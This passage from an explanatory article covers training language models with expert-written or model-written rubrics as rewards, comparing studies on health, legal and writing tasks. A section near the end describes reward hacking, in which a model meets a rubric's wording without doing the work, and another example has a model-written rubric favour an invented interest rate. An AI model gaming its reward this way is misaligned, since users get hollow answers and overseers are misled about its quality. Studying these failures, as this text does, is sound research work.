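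| The answer is under 300 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 14/17 = 0.82 | 12/17 = 0.71 |

Lay raters gave the polished answer the higher reward, but the correct answer scores higher under the rubric. The criteria need unequal weights because each answer meets four of the five, which would otherwise produce a tie. The grader must also be able to tell whether a dose is safe, so a careful specialist would write the safe range into the criterion.

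A rubric can still reinforce a dangerous answer. If the model's answers earned an average reward of 0.5, the polished answer would score well above average, and training would make the wrong dose more common. The developer could prevent this by giving no reward to any answer that fails a safety criterion.

### Rubrics from specialists and from models

If a language model can write good rubrics, developers may not need specialists to do it. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 requests from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. They scored its answers to 1,000 other requests against physicians' criteria. In this experiment, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark instead of adding up weights.

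| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Training with rubrics written by physicians worked no better than training with rubrics written by a model. The 1.1-point difference in the model's favor could easily be chance, since the paper elsewhere reports 37.2% for what seems to be the same kind of rubric that scored 35.9% here. It is surprising that the physicians' rubrics had no advantage, because physicians had also written the criteria for the test.

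The best model-written rubrics depended on expert material, because the model based them on reference answers that stood in for an expert's guidance. Without those answers, the score was 3.9 points lower. But most of the improvement came from having any rubric, since grading with one written without a reference answer still led to a score 8.1 points higher than grading with no rubric. In a similar experiment, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics.

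Imitating expert answers worked worst, although fine-tuning on authors' books had worked well for literary prose. The expert answers may be the problem, since *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on HealthBench's rubrics.

Which model-written rubrics are used can matter much more than whether a model or a physician writes the rubrics. *RubricHub* (2026) raised a HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1 by replacing Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics with its own model-written ones. Tkachenko and colleagues generated several rubrics per request, kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and then added and removed criteria. A model trained on the resulting rubrics scored 3.2 percentage points higher than one trained on rubrics from the best rival method. Tkachenko and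 colleagues did not train a model on the physicians' rubrics for comparison.

Gains from human criteria can also be small. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model to follow complex instructions, using about seven expert-curated criteria per request. The model's score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Even this gain may be overstated, because the researchers used the same requests to pick the best of ten versions of the model and to measure its improvement.

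For writing, too, human criteria had no clear advantage. In *Writer-R1* (2026), models revised their drafts using either human-curated or model-written criteria. One model scored the same with both, and two others scored 0.022 and 0.026 higher with the model-written criteria.

### Where human criteria make a large difference

Results are very different when models judge difficult pairs of answers. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 such pairs and had human annotators write rubrics from the request alone. Seven models each judged the pairs three ways. GPT-5.1, for example, was right 51.5% of the time with no rubric, 54.6% with its own rubrics and 82.9% with the human ones. Across the seven models, human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over the models' own.

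One user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. A model-written rubric instead rewards a correct calculation, so it favors an answer that makes up a 3% rate. Training on that rubric would teach a model to guess at hidden intent, which would harm lay users with vague requests, not specialists.

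The size of the gap is partly due to how the researchers selected pairs. They looked for cases where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and for cases where automated graders reasoned badly. Criteria that models miss probably determine fewer verdicts on ordinary requests, which could explain why physicians' rubrics made no difference in training. The annotators were also not necessarily specialists in each request's subject, so the result shows the value of careful human criteria more than that of professional knowledge.

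Even with human criteria, the seven models misjudged 14.7% to 26.6% of pairs. Sometimes a grader noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was clearer.

In specialist fields, human criteria seem more exacting than models' criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' rubrics failed to reproduce the detailed clinical criteria in human ones. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, found that a human-revised rubric was generally stricter than the models' versions.

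Tkachenko and colleagues measured how well the two kinds of rubric agree by having both rank the same eight answers to each request. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation for their best method was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This seems low, but two specialists' rubrics may not agree much better.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, provide that comparison for medical notes. Two clinicians and a model each wrote a rubric for 823 cases. An automated grader then used the rubrics to rank ten AI-written notes per case, for seven versions of the software:

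| Median agreement between rankings | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Clinician's and model's rubrics | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

The model's rubrics caught up mainly because the clinicians' agreement fell. The later notes scored so high, with a median of about 95%, that there was little difference between them to rank. The company that makes the software paid for the study, which tested rubrics for evaluation, not training.

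### Standards that experts do not state

A model trained with a rubric can learn from it only the standards that its writer manages to express. Shah and colleagues tested this by having each clinician choose the best and worst of several notes before writing a rubric. They accepted the rubric only if the grader using it scored the best note above the worst in all three attempts. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Writing down a judgement was clearly harder than making it, although some of the failures may have been early drafts or the result of grader errors.

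Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and market size. Three were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. The team tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, give the same scores as each expert by editing it with examples of the expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. In some versions, they also included the expert's stated criteria.

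Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, by up to 13 points, made no difference for one and raised it by two points for another. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on a few of each expert's scores raised average accuracy from 16% to 33%. The experts' decisions therefore seem to have contained information that their explanations lacked. However, a larger model might make better use of written criteria. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have been rationalisations.

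The experts were not very consistent over time either. When Lin and colleagues had them rescore some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper's percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact rate is uncertain.

A model can learn experts' criteria from their work, so the experts don't have to explain them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trained one model to write rubrics that separate expert writing from a second model's attempts, then trained the second model on those rubrics, repeating this as the second model improved. The paper reports large gains for academic papers, stories and Wikipedia sections, but warns that the rubrics may be biased towards the model they helped train and do not yet fully capture expert quality.

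### What expert labels cost

The clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric. At $100 an hour, that is $29.50 per rubric, compared with about $0.02 for a model's. Rubrics for 3,500 training requests would cost about $103,000 from clinicians and $70 from a model. A large AI company can easily afford the clinicians' rubrics, but it would need far more than 3,500 to cover every profession.

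Pay is a poor guide to expertise. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts the equivalent of about $30 an hour to revise and evaluate answers, while recruiters in the United States advertised $400 an hour to lawyers in 2026. Researchers who compared highly paid American lawyers with low-paid crowd workers could therefore mistake an effect of pay for an effect of legal knowledge.

Specialists' work also needs checking, which adds to the cost. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark built by 256 professionals with an average of 12.9 years' experience. Other experts worked through 96 of its tasks from scratch and found minor problems with the prompt, rubric or supporting data in 10% of those tasks. Tkachenko and colleagues left an entire chemistry section out of their tests because some of its expert-written criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

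These costs are a reason to have a model draft the criteria and a specialist correct them. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend this, but none of their experiments measures how much the corrections improve a trained model.

### Meeting the criteria without doing the work

A model trained with a rubric as its reward can learn to satisfy the rubric's wording without serving its purpose. If a criterion requires the answer to address interactions with warfarin, the model might earn the points by writing "Check all treatments for interactions with warfarin," which leaves the physician to do the checking. A criterion that names a particular drug to avoid is harder to satisfy with a general instruction.

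The Rubricon method guards against such answers in several ways. It has a model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might overlook, and turns the faults that a reviewer finds into new criteria. It also has a model write an answer that meets every existing criterion, then looks for what is still missing. It then removes criteria that an evasive or weak answer could meet. Together, these steps raised the correlation with experts' rubrics from 0.36 to 0.41, so the original rubrics probably contained such gaps. But the rubrics came from models, and the experiment did not measure how often a trained model exploited them.

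There is also some evidence against the worry. *RubricHub* found that accuracy, completeness and communication improved together during training, and took this as a sign that the model was not simply exploiting one part of the rubric. This suggests the model was not relying on crude tricks, such as padding an answer to look complete, but it is less informative about faults that no criterion mentions, since those would not lower any score.

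### Whether laypeople would like the results

Answers that please specialists could be too technical or too terse for everyone else. None of these training experiments had laypeople compare a model before and after it learned from experts, so the evidence is indirect. In MultiPref, experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order, which suggests their overall preferences were similar. But crowd workers in the earlier jargon experiment strongly disliked technical language that a physician might want.

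Rubrics can limit this conflict because their writers can consider who is asking. Zhang and colleagues' RubricBench gives the example of a request to explain blockchain to grandparents, which implies that the answer should avoid jargon. Simple comparisons leave more room for a specialist's own taste. A pharmacologist shown two answers about warfarin might prefer the one written for pharmacologists, and the reward model would learn to score such answers higher for patients too. To prevent this, a developer could tell raters who sent each request and ask them to choose the answer that would help that person most.
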